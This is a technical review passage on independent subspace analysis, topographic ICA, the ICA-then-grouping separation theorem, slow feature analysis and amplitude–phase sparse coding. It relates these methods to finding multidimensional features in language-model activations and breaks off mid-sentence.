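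The product of a filter's input and its response corresponds to Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes when the cells at both ends are active. The factor $g$ depends on the whole group's energy, so in a neural implementation it would have to reach the filter as feedback from a complex cell. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's objective therefore suggests a possible role for feedback connections from complex to simple cells, but its success on images is not evidence that the brain uses this rule.

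### Subspaces from photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer cut 16×16 patches at random positions from monochrome photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted the average brightness from each patch, reduced the 256 dimensions to the 160 directions of largest variance, and whitened the result. They then divided the 160 dimensions into 40 subspaces of four. The learned filters in each subspace had similar orientations, stripe widths and positions but different phases. The objective does not include phase, and the patches were in no particular order, so the pairing of filters with different phases, which Adelson and Bergen had built in by hand, came from the image statistics.

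To measure invariance, the researchers found the Gabor pattern that excited a unit most, then varied its phase, position or orientation, one at a time. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) repeated this procedure on a related model in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* and described the results as very similar to those for ISA, both qualitatively and quantitatively. The pooled energy usually stayed above half of its maximum at every phase, whereas a single filter's absolute response falls to zero twice per cycle. The pooled units also tolerated larger displacements than single filters, but were about equally selective for orientation.

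Half the maximum is well short of the constant energy of an ideal quadrature pair, but it understates the invariance of the norm because the researchers plotted the squared norm for the groups and the unsquared response for the single filters. When the squared norm is at 50% of its maximum, the norm is at 71%.

The learned subspaces group filters whose response energies are correlated. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite Simoncelli and Schwartz, who found that this correlation is the main dependence between the outputs of oriented filters on images. An edge or a textured region produces strong responses in several filters at the same place, and the sign of each response depends on the exact position. On data without such energy correlations, the algorithm would still return 40 groups of four, because the number and size of the groups are inputs.

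### Overlapping groups on a grid

Every group in ISA has a sharp boundary, but image filters vary continuously in orientation and position. Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the separate tuples with a grid on which each component may depend on its neighbours. The method, topographic ICA, starts from a simple way to make two components active together,

$$s_i = \sigma z_i, \qquad s_j = \sigma z_j,$$

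where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and both components share the random scale $\sigma$. The components are uncorrelated, since their signs are independent, but the covariance of their energies equals the variance of $\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The two components then switch on and off together, and the covariance of their energies is 1. If the $z$ variables are Gaussian, each component has a kurtosis of 3, so switching a Gaussian variable on and off is enough to make it sparse. The joint density of $s_i$ and $s_j$ is also round, as in ISA. The group has a clear presence or absence, but no preferred axes.

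On the grid, every component has its own scale, which it computes from hidden variables in its neighbourhood:

$$\sigma_i = \phi\Big(\sum_k h(i,k)\,u_k\Big).$$

The $u_k$ are independent, non-negative and sparse, $h(i,k)$ is the neighbourhood function, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity. In the simplest version, $h(i,k)$ is 1 when $i$ and $k$ are the same grid position or adjacent ones, including diagonally, and 0 otherwise. Nearby components share most of their hidden variables and so tend to be active together. Components whose neighbourhoods do not overlap share none and are independent.

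The likelihood of this model requires an integral over all the hidden variables, which has no closed form. Hyvärinen and colleagues made the $z$ variables Gaussian and set $\phi(y) = y^{-1/2}$, which turns the density into a function of the energies of the neighbourhoods alone. One obstacle remained, a factor $\sqrt{\sum_k h(i,k)u_k}$ that ties the hidden variables together. They replaced it with $\sqrt{h(i,i)u_i}$, keeping only one term of the sum. Since none of the terms is negative, this can only make the factor smaller, so the approximation is a lower bound on the true likelihood. The integral then splits into separate one-dimensional integrals, and the log-likelihood becomes

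$$\log \tilde L(W) = \sum_t\sum_j G\Big(\sum_i h(i,j)(w_i\cdot x_t)^2\Big) + T\log|\det W|.$$

The formula differs from the one for ISA only in which squared responses it adds together.

| Method | $h(i,j) = 1$ when | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | $i = j$ | One component each |
| ISA | $i$ and $j$ are in the same tuple | Separate tuples |
| Topographic ICA | $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid | One per component, overlapping |

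With 160 components and 3×3 neighbourhoods, there are 160 groups of nine, and every component belongs to nine of them. If $G$ is the negative square root, two active components of size 1 add a penalty of 14.5 when they are side by side, 16.2 when they are two steps apart in a row, and 18 when their neighbourhoods no longer overlap. In ISA the penalty takes only two values, 1.4 within a group and 2 across groups. Because the penalty in topographic ICA rises gradually with distance, filters that are often active together end up close to one another on the map.

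Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial data with 20 components on a ring. The algorithm recovered both the components and their order from several random starts when it used the neighbourhood function that had generated the data, which is the easiest case. It found only local patches of order when the function was too narrow. A function that was somewhat too wide improved convergence, which surprised them.

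The image experiments used 50,000 patches prepared as for ISA and a grid whose opposite edges join, so that no component sits at a border. The learned filters were again oriented stripes, and adjacent filters were similar in position, orientation and stripe width, but not in phase. With 3×3 neighbourhoods, stripe width strongly influenced the layout. With 5×5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position determined most of it, and the filters became more elongated. A neighbourhood of a component and its four nearest neighbours imposed too little order, and the result was close to that of ordinary ICA. Group size therefore affects which similarities the map shows, as well as how much invariance a group provides.

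The invariance test gave unsatisfactory results on these maps, probably because they had too few dimensions for the filters to change smoothly across the grid. Hyvärinen and colleagues obtained the figures above from larger 32×32 patches reduced to 625 dimensions, on a 25×25 grid with 5×5 neighbourhoods. Hoyer and Hyvarinen (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, interpret each neighbourhood as one feature subspace and therefore as one complex cell. Neighbouring subspaces share most of their filters, so they are not independent.

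Two components being adjacent on the map is weaker evidence that they are related than their belonging to the same independent subspace. In a separate experiment, Hyvärinen and colleagues analysed two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's head, using a ring of 20 components. Seven signals from biting ended up next to one another, as did two signals from eye movements and blinks. But the heartbeat was next to the signal from a digital watch a metre away. When the researchers repeated the analysis from other starting values, the muscle signals clustered practically every time and the eye signals quite often, but the heartbeat and the watch did not consistently appear together. Every component has to be placed somewhere on the map, so researchers need to repeat the analysis before interpreting which components are neighbours.

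### Stacked subspaces on video

ISA remained mainly a method for small image patches until 2011, when Le, Zou and colleagues applied it to video in *Learning hierarchical invariant spatio-temporal features for action recognition with independent subspace analysis*. They described ISA as a two-layer network in which the first layer computes the filter responses and the second outputs the norm of each group. Training minimises the sum of these norms, as in the formula above.

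The main obstacle was the orthogonalisation after every update. Its computing time grows with the cube of the input dimension, and a block of video has many more pixels than a still patch. Le and colleagues trained a small ISA network on small blocks and applied copies of it at overlapping positions across a larger block. They then used principal component analysis to reduce and whiten the combined outputs, and trained a second ISA network on the result. Training took one to two hours instead of days.

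They reported that the pooled units in the first layer responded to moving edges, were sensitive to speed and orientation, and tolerated small changes in position. Their main test used four collections of short videos labelled with human actions. To keep the results comparable with earlier work, they used an existing recognition pipeline and replaced only its hand-designed features with the outputs of both ISA layers. When they shortened the video blocks from ten frames to two, recognition performance on the film dataset Hollywood2 fell by 10%.

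| Dataset | Best earlier result | Stacked ISA, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Hollywood2 | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| UCF sports | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| YouTube | 71.2% | 75.8% |

These were the best published results at the time. *Action Recognition Using Hierarchical Independent Subspace Analysis* (2015) cites later work that surpassed them, reaching 64.3% on Hollywood2 and 85.4% on YouTube with features that follow moving points through a video. Lan (2016), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, used an improved form of ISA to learn descriptors for the hand-designed methods and reported that they significantly outperformed the original descriptors.

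The video results are good evidence that group norms carry useful information about a scene. They are weaker evidence that each subspace corresponds to something a person could name, since a classifier needs only the combined output of many units. Le and colleagues illustrated invariance with the response curves of a few randomly selected units, and found the units in their second layer harder to interpret.

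### Number, size and independence of the subspaces

The constraint $WW^\top = I$ makes the components orthogonal, so ISA can have no more components than the data has dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so ISA could find at most 384 two-dimensional subspaces in them, while Engels and colleagues clustered roughly 25,000 SAE atoms from the same model. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, most features cannot fit in an ISA solution, and those that overlap cannot all keep their true directions.

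Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the number of possible independent components in images seems larger than ICA can estimate at once, and may be infinite. A run of ICA returns an arbitrary subset that depends on its starting values. They introduced the topographic map partly for this reason, hoping to steer the estimate towards a set with a meaningful order. The map orders the chosen components but does not increase their number.

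The theory does not require groups of equal size. Cardoso's heartbeat example had a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional component, and Szabó and colleagues' general theory, in their work on subspace deconvolution, allows sizes to differ. Hyvärinen and Hoyer simplified the model by using one size and one density for all their subspaces. This makes the likelihood easy to write down, but fitting a single model then cannot show that one feature needs two directions and another needs five. The topographic version replaces the list of groups with a neighbourhood function, but Hyvärinen and colleagues also fixed that in advance and left learning it from data to future work.

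Subspaces are only approximately independent, even for the images on which these methods worked. In the 3×3 topographic map, the covariance of energies fell with distance on the grid, as the model predicts, but levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues attributed this to images not following the model exactly, and expected the remaining dependence to vanish with much larger patches. A high-contrast patch raises the energy of many filters at once, which would keep the covariance above zero in small patches.

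Features in a language model can violate independence in the opposite way, by almost never occurring together. A strict search for independent subspaces would put two such features into one subspace, although they are separate concepts. The sum of norms can't be used to decide whether to group them, because it is the same whether they are in one group or two. Engels and colleagues' definition of a multidimensional feature handles this case with its condition on mixtures, which has no counterpart in ISA.

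ISA also approximates the density inside a subspace. The density depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so all angles are equally likely. This suits the phase of a stripe in a randomly placed patch, but not the weekdays, which Gupta and colleagues found along seven separate spokes. An ISA model with the correct plane would give a point halfway between the Monday and Tuesday spokes the same density as a point at the same distance on the Monday spoke.

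## Running ICA first and grouping the components afterwards, 1998–2012

Hyvärinen and Hoyer's algorithm learns the filters and their groups together. Cardoso had suspected that it would be enough to run ordinary ICA and then sort the components into groups, and later computer experiments supported him. Szabó and colleagues point out that algorithms built for ISA were no more efficient than ICA followed by a search for the best grouping, and sometimes gave worse results. In 2006 they proved that this two-step method works for certain kinds of source. The method is useful because ICA can handle many dimensions, while estimating the joint entropy of several coordinates at once takes a lot of computation.

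### Splitting the cost

ISA tries to minimise the mutual information $I$ between tuples, which is zero when they are independent. If $y_1,\dots,y_D$ are the filter responses and $S_q$ lists the filters in tuple $q$, then

$$I(y^1,\dots,y^M) = I(y_1,\dots,y_D) - \sum_q I(y_i : i\in S_q).$$

ICA minimises $I(y_1,\dots,y_D)$, the dependence among all the single responses. The sum that follows is the dependence inside the tuples. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* calls it "a kind of anti-ICA term", because it should be large in ISA. Sorting the responses into different tuples changes only this sum.

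For example, suppose one plane of the data holds the twelve months, evenly spaced on a circle, and another holds the twelve hours on a clock face. All positions are equally likely, the month and the hour are independent, and a little noise, equal in all directions, blurs each point. With well-chosen perpendicular axes, each coordinate in a plane takes six values, so it has 2.58 bits of entropy. Two independent coordinates would have 5.17 bits together, but twelve positions have only 3.58, so the coordinates share 1.58 bits. The ICA term for both planes together is 3.17 bits. Putting the two month coordinates in one tuple and the two hour coordinates in the other subtracts all of it, leaving zero. If each tuple gets one month coordinate and one hour coordinate, nothing is subtracted and 3.17 bits remain.

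The shortcut minimises the ICA term, fixes the resulting axes, and then searches for the best way to group them into tuples. It could fail if some other rotation had a slightly worse ICA term but much more dependence inside the tuples. The separation theorem gives conditions that rule this out.

### The inequality behind the theorem

The theorem needs one property of each source. Let $u_1,\dots,u_d$ be the coordinates of a source inside its subspace and $H$ the entropy. For every list of weights whose squares add up to 1, the source must satisfy

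$$H\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i^2\, H(u_i).$$

In words, a mixture of the coordinates has at least the weighted average of their entropies. Independent variables always satisfy this. The entropy power inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that $e^{2H(a+b)} \ge e^{2H(a)} + e^{2H(b)}$ for independent $a$ and $b$. Multiplying a variable by $w$ adds $\ln|w|$ to its entropy, so it multiplies $e^{2H}$ by $w^2$. The inequality for a weighted mixture becomes

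$$e^{2H(\sum_i w_i u_i)} \ge \sum_i w_i^2\, e^{2H(u_i)},$$

and taking logarithms gives the required property, because the logarithm of a weighted average is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms.

Now take any rotation $W$ of the true coordinates $s_j$. Each response is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}s_j$. The parts of this sum that come from different subspaces are independent, so the entropy power inequality covers them. The parts that come from the same subspace may be dependent, and there the proof uses the assumed property. Together they give

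$$H(y_i) \ge \sum_j W_{ij}^2\,H(s_j).$$

Adding this up over all the filters removes $W$, since the squares in each column of a rotation matrix sum to 1:

$$\sum_i H(y_i) \ge \sum_j H(s_j).$$

For whitened data, the left-hand side is the ICA cost plus a constant, so no rotation has a lower ICA cost than the true coordinates. The ISA solution is therefore the ICA solution with its components reordered. The subspaces may have different dimensions.

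The argument shows that the true coordinates are among the minima, but it does not rule out other coordinates with the same objective value. Gaussian sources satisfy the inequality, and for them every rotation gives the same objective value, including rotations that mix the subspaces. Szabó and colleagues exclude this case by assuming non-Gaussian sources.

### Months, weekdays and the 90° condition

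The property is hard to check for an arbitrary source, so *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz) lists families of sources that have it. The simplest are spherically symmetric sources, whose density does not change under rotation. Every projection of such a source has the same distribution, so both sides of the inequality are equal. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's density, which depends only on the norm, belongs to this family. Elliptically symmetric sources also have the property, because whitening makes them spherical.

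For two-dimensional sources, it is enough that the density is unchanged by a 90° rotation. The projections onto any two perpendicular axes then have the same entropy. If one axis has the lowest possible entropy, so does its perpendicular, and every mixture of the two has at least that much. The source's original axes do not matter, because ISA determines a subspace only up to rotation. Qualifying densities include those unchanged both by swapping the two coordinates and by changing the sign of either one. Some weakly dependent pairs also qualify, but Szabó and colleagues knew of no version of the weak-dependence criterion for more than two dimensions.

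The months meet the 90° condition because a quarter turn moves each one exactly three places, but the seven weekdays, evenly spaced and equally likely, do not, because a quarter turn moves each one 1.75 places. When the noise is very small, the entropy of a projection depends almost entirely on how many points land on the same value. The entropies in bits, without a constant for the noise, are as follows.

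| Axis | Twelve months | Seven weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Through a point | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| Halfway between two neighbouring points | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Any other direction | 3.58 | 2.81 |

For the months, ICA should pick axes halfway between neighbouring months. One such axis runs from January and February to July and August, and its perpendicular runs from April and May to October and November. Someone who saw only the first axis might label it a season feature and miss the circle. The many tokens that name no month add a cluster at the centre, which does not affect the symmetry.

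For the weekdays, an axis halfway between two days passes through the day opposite, so there are seven low-entropy axes, 25.7° apart. No two are perpendicular, so any pair of perpendicular axes includes at least one with an entropy of 2.81. The inequality then fails for a mixture that points along another low-entropy axis, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the weekdays.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and ICA can still separate weekday planes. Suppose the data contain two independent planes with seven points each. If each filter draws on only one plane, the entropies of the filter responses can total 9.5 bits, 1.95 plus 2.81 for each plane. A filter that draws on both planes adds two independent values, so its response has an entropy of at least 3.17 bits. If any filter mixes the planes, at least two must, and the total is then at least 10.2 bits. The solution with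 the lowest total entropy therefore keeps the planes separate. An ICA algorithm based on kurtosis could not distinguish the weekdays from a full circle, because seven evenly spaced points have the same kurtosis, −1.5, in every direction. Real weekdays are less evenly spaced than this, and real months need not be evenly spaced or equally common either.

It remained unclear in general which sources satisfy the theorem, and Szabó and colleagues cite only a partial justification by Fabian Theis, which concerns local minima. But Póczos and colleagues found that the shortcut also worked on sources outside the proven cases. They built ten independent sources with two to five dimensions each, 30 in total. The two-dimensional sources were uniform distributions over the shapes of letters, most of which look different after a 90° turn. They hid the sources in a 60-dimensional time series, removed what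 the past of the series could predict, and ran ICA on the rest. After grouping, the recovered two- and three-dimensional shapes matched the originals up to rotation.

### Sorting the components

Sorting the components into groups is hard even though the axes are already fixed, because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly. Twenty components can form ten pairs in about 655 million ways. The 160 components of Hyvärinen and Hoyer's image experiment can form 40 groups of four in more than $10^{181}$ ways. Scoring each grouping also requires estimating the dependence among several variables, and there are even more groupings if the group sizes are unknown.

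Póczos and colleagues replaced the search with clustering. They estimated the mutual information between every pair of components by looking for nonlinear functions of the two that correlate strongly. They then built a graph with the components as nodes, weighted the link between each pair by its mutual information, and cut the graph into clusters with strong links within them and weak links between them. The clusters can have different sizes, so nobody has to know the dimensions of the subspaces in advance. In the 30-dimensional test, this step sorted the components into subspaces of two, three, four and five dimensions.

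They also applied the method to 4,800 computer-generated pictures of 800 faces with six expressions each. After compressing the data to 60 dimensions, they looked for four subspaces, whose components corresponded mostly to mouths, eyebrows, eyes and the outlines of faces. This case has no ground truth, and the researchers chose the number of subspaces themselves.

Pairwise measurements can miss a group entirely. For example, three coordinates might each be +1 or −1, with a little noise, and have a product that is always +1. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. Every link between them would have zero weight, so clustering would have no basis for grouping them. In ordinary ICA, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that if every pair of components is independent, all the components are jointly independent. This does not carry over to ISA, although Póczos and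 colleagues report that pairwise methods work well in many practical cases.

The average product of squares, $E[s_i^2 s_j^2]$, is easier to compute than mutual information and equals 1 when two components of variance 1 are independent. However, it can also equal 1 when they are dependent. Suppose a circular feature is active on a share $p$ of the inputs, with every angle equally likely, and is represented by two components that respond to nothing else. The average is then $1/(2p)$. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs gives 50, and one that is always active gives 0.5, but at $p=\tfrac12$ the average is exactly 1 even though the components are dependent. Most features in a language model should be rare enough for the measure to work.

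### When the subspaces are unique

The separation theorem concerns how to reach an ISA solution, not whether that solution is unique. Without a further requirement it is not unique, because the whole space also counts as one independent subspace, with nothing outside it to depend on. In the example above, the months and hours can be treated as two independent planes or as one independent four-dimensional subspace.

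Gutch and Theis (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*, removed this ambiguity by requiring subspaces to be irreducible, meaning that no change of basis splits them into independent parts. Their 2012 article, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proves that the decomposition is then unique for any random vector with finite covariance, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the subspaces or choosing another basis within one. The distribution of the data therefore determines the number and sizes of the subspaces, whereas Hyvärinen and Hoyer had to choose them.

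Gaussian parts limit this uniqueness. After whitening, a Gaussian vector always splits into independent single coordinates, so an irreducible subspace with two or more dimensions is never Gaussian. If two or more coordinates are Gaussian, the data cannot determine their individual axes, as in ordinary ICA.

The decomposition is unique even when the 90° condition fails. A noisy weekday plane is irreducible, so it belongs to that decomposition whether or not ICA followed by grouping can find it. Irreducibility in this sense still allows a subspace that joins two features that never occur together, which Engels and colleagues' condition on mixtures excludes.

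### ICA on language-model activations

The two-step plan needs a reliable ICA solution first, which was hard to get on language models for a long time. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute this partly to FastICA, the usual algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts all the directions until they stop changing. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from random positions in 10,000 documents. On GPT-2 Small, the standard version converged in only 2 of 12 layers.

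They made three changes to get more layers to converge. First, they divided each activation by its length before fitting, because a few tokens have extremely long activations that dominate the statistics. This raised the number of converged layers from 2 to 8. Second, they accepted a layer if 95% of its directions had converged and marked the remaining directions as unstable, which raised the number to 10. Third, for layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Dividing by length discards the activation's overall strength, and it also removes a source of dependence that affects the energies of all components together, much as contrast does in image patches.

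The resulting components were often interpretable. Liu and Han sampled 50 from each of three models, and annotators proposed labels and tested them on prompts that should and should not activate the component. They could label 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. Because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, its positive and negative ends could get different labels. Most components matched a single word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter, and some followed a topic or a long stretch of text.

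Liu and Han compared the components with public SAEs on two tests from the benchmark suite SAEBench, using two layers per model. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a category of text, such as world news, from the few most informative features. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis. In the other test, they removed the features most associated with one category and measured whether this affected only the classifier for that category. ICA did better when they removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or overtook it at larger numbers. Liu and Han caution that this second test is sensitive to its settings.

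Most ICA components had only a moderate cosine similarity to the closest SAE atom, and some had almost none. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, the strongest SAE atoms mostly peaked at one word, whereas several ICA components stayed active across related words such as "deposit" and "cash". These results support ICA as a way to find useful single directions with little compute. They provide little evidence about subspaces, because the labels and benchmarks treat components one at a time. FastICA has the same limit on the number of components as ISA, and the separation theorem does not cover overcomplete dictionaries because it assumes an invertible mixture.

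### Dependence between components of word embeddings

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied the second step to simpler data, 300-dimensional word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. After running ICA, they computed the average product of squares for every pair of components, which is 1 when the two are independent. The components for food dishes and beer scored 1.93, and those for DNA and acids scored 2.32. The components for dishes and for occupations such as statesman and astronomer scored 0.99.

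To test whether high scores reflect meaning, they asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two word lists was closer to a component's own top words. One list came from a strongly correlated component and the other from a component chosen at random from the least correlated 30%. The model chose the most correlated component 69% of the time and the weakly correlated one 27%. With the fifth most correlated component, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The scores carry information about meaning, but they are far from reliable for any single pair.

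Oyama and colleagues then kept the 150 components that were easiest to interpret and linked them into a tree with the largest possible total score. Clustering the tree put spacecraft, aircraft and ships together, and also software licences, Windows and processors. This is nearly the procedure that Póczos and colleagues had used, with correlations of squares in place of mutual information. (Engels and colleagues' clustering of SAE atoms follows a similar plan, but with cosine similarity.)

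The clusters are probably not multidimensional features in the sense of the weekday circle. The words that contributed most to the link between DNA and acids, such as "ribose" and "biosynthesis", relate to both. Two separate features that often occurred together would produce the same pattern. The scores are also low for a shared subspace. A circle that was active on 1% of words and was the only feature using its two components would score 50, although the score would fall if other features used those components too. A tree connects all the components whether or not they belong together, so the links alone cannot show the boundaries between groups.

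The embeddings also show a practical limit of the uniqueness theorem. Many pairs of components were somewhat dependent, with no sharp division between dependent and independent pairs. If weak dependences like these connect all 300 components and no change of basis removes them, the only exact irreducible decomposition is a single 300-dimensional subspace. To get smaller subspaces, a researcher has to choose how much dependence to ignore, and the theorem doesn't determine that threshold.

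## Slowness and amplitude–phase codes: grouping by change over time, 1991–2012

The order of frames in a video gives further evidence about which directions belong together. When an edge drifts across an image patch, the pixels and the responses of single filters change from frame to frame, but the edge stays in view for a while. Several researchers built learning rules on this difference, treating what persists as the feature and what changes as its details. In the energy model, this means the group norm should change slowly while the position inside the subspace changes quickly. Kohonen's episodes had used the same cue, but someone had to prepare them, whereas ordinary video already contains such sequences.

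### A trace of recent activity

Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, adapted Hebbian learning to sequences with a rule now known as the trace rule. It replaces the unit's current activity $y$ with a running average $\bar y$:

$$\bar y(t) = (1-\delta)\,\bar y(t-1) + \delta\, y(t), \qquad \Delta w_j = \alpha\,\bar y(t)\,\big(x_j(t) - w_j\big).$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ its weight, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\delta$ the speed at which old activity fades. Suppose a line sweeps across three positions, the unit initially responds only at the first, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The trace is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the three positions. The unit does not respond at the second position, but its trace is still 0.25, so the weight from that position rises from zero by $0.25\alpha$. After enough sweeps, the unit responds at all three positions.

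Földiák's network learned to tolerate shifts in this way, and he suggested that complex cells might acquire their shift invariance similarly. Rolls and Milward (2000) later found that their model of the visual system worked better when the trace contained only activity from earlier presentations. With such a trace, the unit in the example would learn nothing at the first position, where it already responds, and twice as much as before at the other two.

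### Slow feature analysis

The trace rule specifies how weights change, but not what the unit ends up computing. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, started from an explicit objective instead. Given an input signal $x(t)$, they look for functions $g_j$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ solve

$$\min\ \langle \dot y_j^2\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle y_j\rangle = 0,\quad \langle y_j^2\rangle = 1,\quad \langle y_i y_j\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } i<j.$$

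The angle brackets are averages over time, and the dot is the rate of change. The variance constraint rules out a constant output, which would be perfectly slow but carry no information. The last constraint keeps the other outputs from being copies of the slowest one. Each function uses only the current input, so it cannot average the signal over time.

The problem is difficult for arbitrary functions but becomes linear algebra if $g_j$ has to be, for example, a polynomial of degree two. With two inputs, one first replaces $(x_1, x_2)$ with the five terms $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. Subtracting the averages and whitening comes next, after which any set of perpendicular unit directions satisfies the constraints. The last step is to compute the covariance matrix of the whitened signal's time derivative and keep the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. In terms of the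 unwhitened expansion $h$, this means solving

$$\langle \dot h\dot h^\top\rangle\, w = \mu\,\langle hh^\top\rangle\, w,$$

where each eigenvalue $\mu$ is the mean squared derivative of the output $w \cdot h$. The outputs therefore come in order from slowest to fastest.

Wiskott's online introduction, also titled *Slow feature analysis* (2003), illustrates the steps with a point that moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola moves slowly up and down. The point's coordinates satisfy $x_2 = x_1^2 + c(t)$, where $c(t)$ is the parabola's slow movement. Neither coordinate varies slowly, but $x_2 - x_1^2$ recovers $c(t)$.

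The same steps can recover the energy model. Suppose a grating drifts steadily past a quadrature pair while its contrast rises and falls, and that the phase turns ten times for every rise and fall. The two responses are

$$x_1 = \sqrt{1+\cos t}\,\cos 10t, \qquad x_2 = \sqrt{1+\cos t}\,\sin 10t.$$

After rescaling to variance 1, the mean squared derivatives of several candidate outputs are as follows.

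| Output | Mean squared derivative |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 100 |
| $x_1^2$ | 241 |
| $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ | 400 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 400 |
| $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ | 1 |

Squaring one response makes it vary faster, because the square completes two cycles for every cycle of the grating. The fast part cancels only when the two squares are summed. Slow feature analysis would therefore return the pooled energy as its slowest output, although its objective has no term for pairs or phases.

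Slow feature analysis is guaranteed to find the best functions within the chosen family because its solution comes from an eigenvalue problem. Wiskott and Sejnowski stacked several stages of it into a simple model of the visual system and trained the model on one-dimensional objects. The same network learned to ignore position, size, rotation or contrast, depending on the training sequences, and generalised to new objects after training on only a few. Its performance fell when it had to learn several invariances at once. In *Applying slow feature analysis to image sequences yields a rich repertoire*, Berkes and Wiskott (2002) applied the method to sequences they made by transforming natural images and obtained units that shared many properties with complex cells.

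Slow feature analysis does not need a group size in advance, but each of its outputs can depend on many directions. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) applied a quadratic version to shifting image patches with 100 dimensions. The resulting units were sensitive to about 80 dimensions on average, while neurons recorded from the primary visual cortex were sensitive to only a few. The quadratic expansion is also computationally demanding. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it has 296,064 terms, and their covariance matrix has about 88 billion entries.

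### Activity levels that persist

A response can change sign in every frame and still remain strong. In topographic ICA, a shared random scale links two components, and such a scale can also link one component's values at two moments. If the scale stays the same from one frame to the next while the rest of the response varies at random, the component's values in the two frames are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated.

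Hurri and Hyvärinen used this kind of dependence in *Simple-cell-like receptive fields maximize temporal coherence in natural video* (2003). They looked for linear filters whose activity levels, ignoring sign, correlate as strongly as possible over time. Slow feature analysis penalises change in the output itself, so it needs a nonlinear function to be insensitive to sign. Temporal coherence instead applies the nonlinearity when measuring correlation. The filters that maximised it resembled simple cells.

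Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen (2003) then combined three regularities in a model they called "bubbles": activity is sparse, it spreads across neighbouring components on a grid as in topographic ICA, and it lasts for several frames. A bubble is a burst of activity limited in both grid position and time. Within a bubble, the sizes of the responses rise and fall together, but their signs need not agree.

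### Sparse coding with complex numbers

Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, built the slow size and the fast remainder into a dictionary. Each atom has two parts, $A_i^R$ and $A_i^I$, which they call its real and imaginary parts, and the coefficient consists of an amplitude $a_i$ and a phase $\varphi_i$. The brightness at position $x$ in frame $t$ is

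$$I(x,t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\big[\cos\varphi_i(t)\,A_i^R(x) + \sin\varphi_i(t)\,A_i^I(x)\big] + n(x,t),$$

where $n$ is noise. The complex numbers are a compact notation for a group of two real atoms, whose coefficients are $a_i\cos\varphi_i$ and $a_i\sin\varphi_i$. The amplitude is the group norm. Writing $\hat I$ for the reconstruction, the objective is

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{x,t}\big[I(x,t)-\hat I(x,t)\big]^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,t} a_i(t) + \sum_{i,t}\big[a_i(t)-a_i(t-1)\big]^2.$$

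The middle term penalises the sum of group norms, as in ISA. The last term penalises changes in a group's norm from one frame to the next. Neither term depends on the phase, so the phase can take whatever value best fits the image.

Replacing the requirement of perpendicular filters with a reconstruction error lets the dictionary have more atoms than the patch has dimensions. Finding the code for each frame then takes an iterative search. Each step projects the difference between the image and the current reconstruction onto each pair of atoms. The part of this projection along the pair's current direction changes the amplitude, and the part at right angles to it changes the phase.

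Suppose the two atoms of a pair are perpendicular, the pair has an amplitude of 1 and a phase of 0, and the remaining error projects onto the atoms as (0.3, 0.4). With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the error pushes the amplitude up by 0.3 and the sparseness penalty pushes it down by 0.1. If the amplitude in the previous frame was 0.8, the smoothness term pushes it down by another 0.4. The net effect is −0.2, so the amplitude shrinks. No penalty acts on the phase, so it increases in proportion to 0.4. Once the amplitudes and phases settle, each atom changes slightly to reduce the remaining error, the program rescales it to unit length, and the search starts again on new frames.

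Cadieu and Olshausen trained 400 such pairs on 20×20 patches from nature footage of animals in grasslands along rivers and streams. They whitened the frames in space but not in time. The pairs became local oriented stripes, with real and imaginary parts roughly a quarter-cycle apart. In a related paper with Warland, *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), they emphasise that the objective does not enforce this pairing. The amplitudes changed much more smoothly over time than the separate real and imaginary coefficients, and the phase rose steadily while something moved through the patch. Cadieu and Olshausen note that a phase shift could stand for any transformation between related features, not only a shift in the image. This is closer to what a language model requires, because the circle of weekdays has an angle but involves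 no movement through space.

A second layer learned which phase changes occur together. If $\dot\varphi_i(t)$ is the change in phase since the previous frame, the model is

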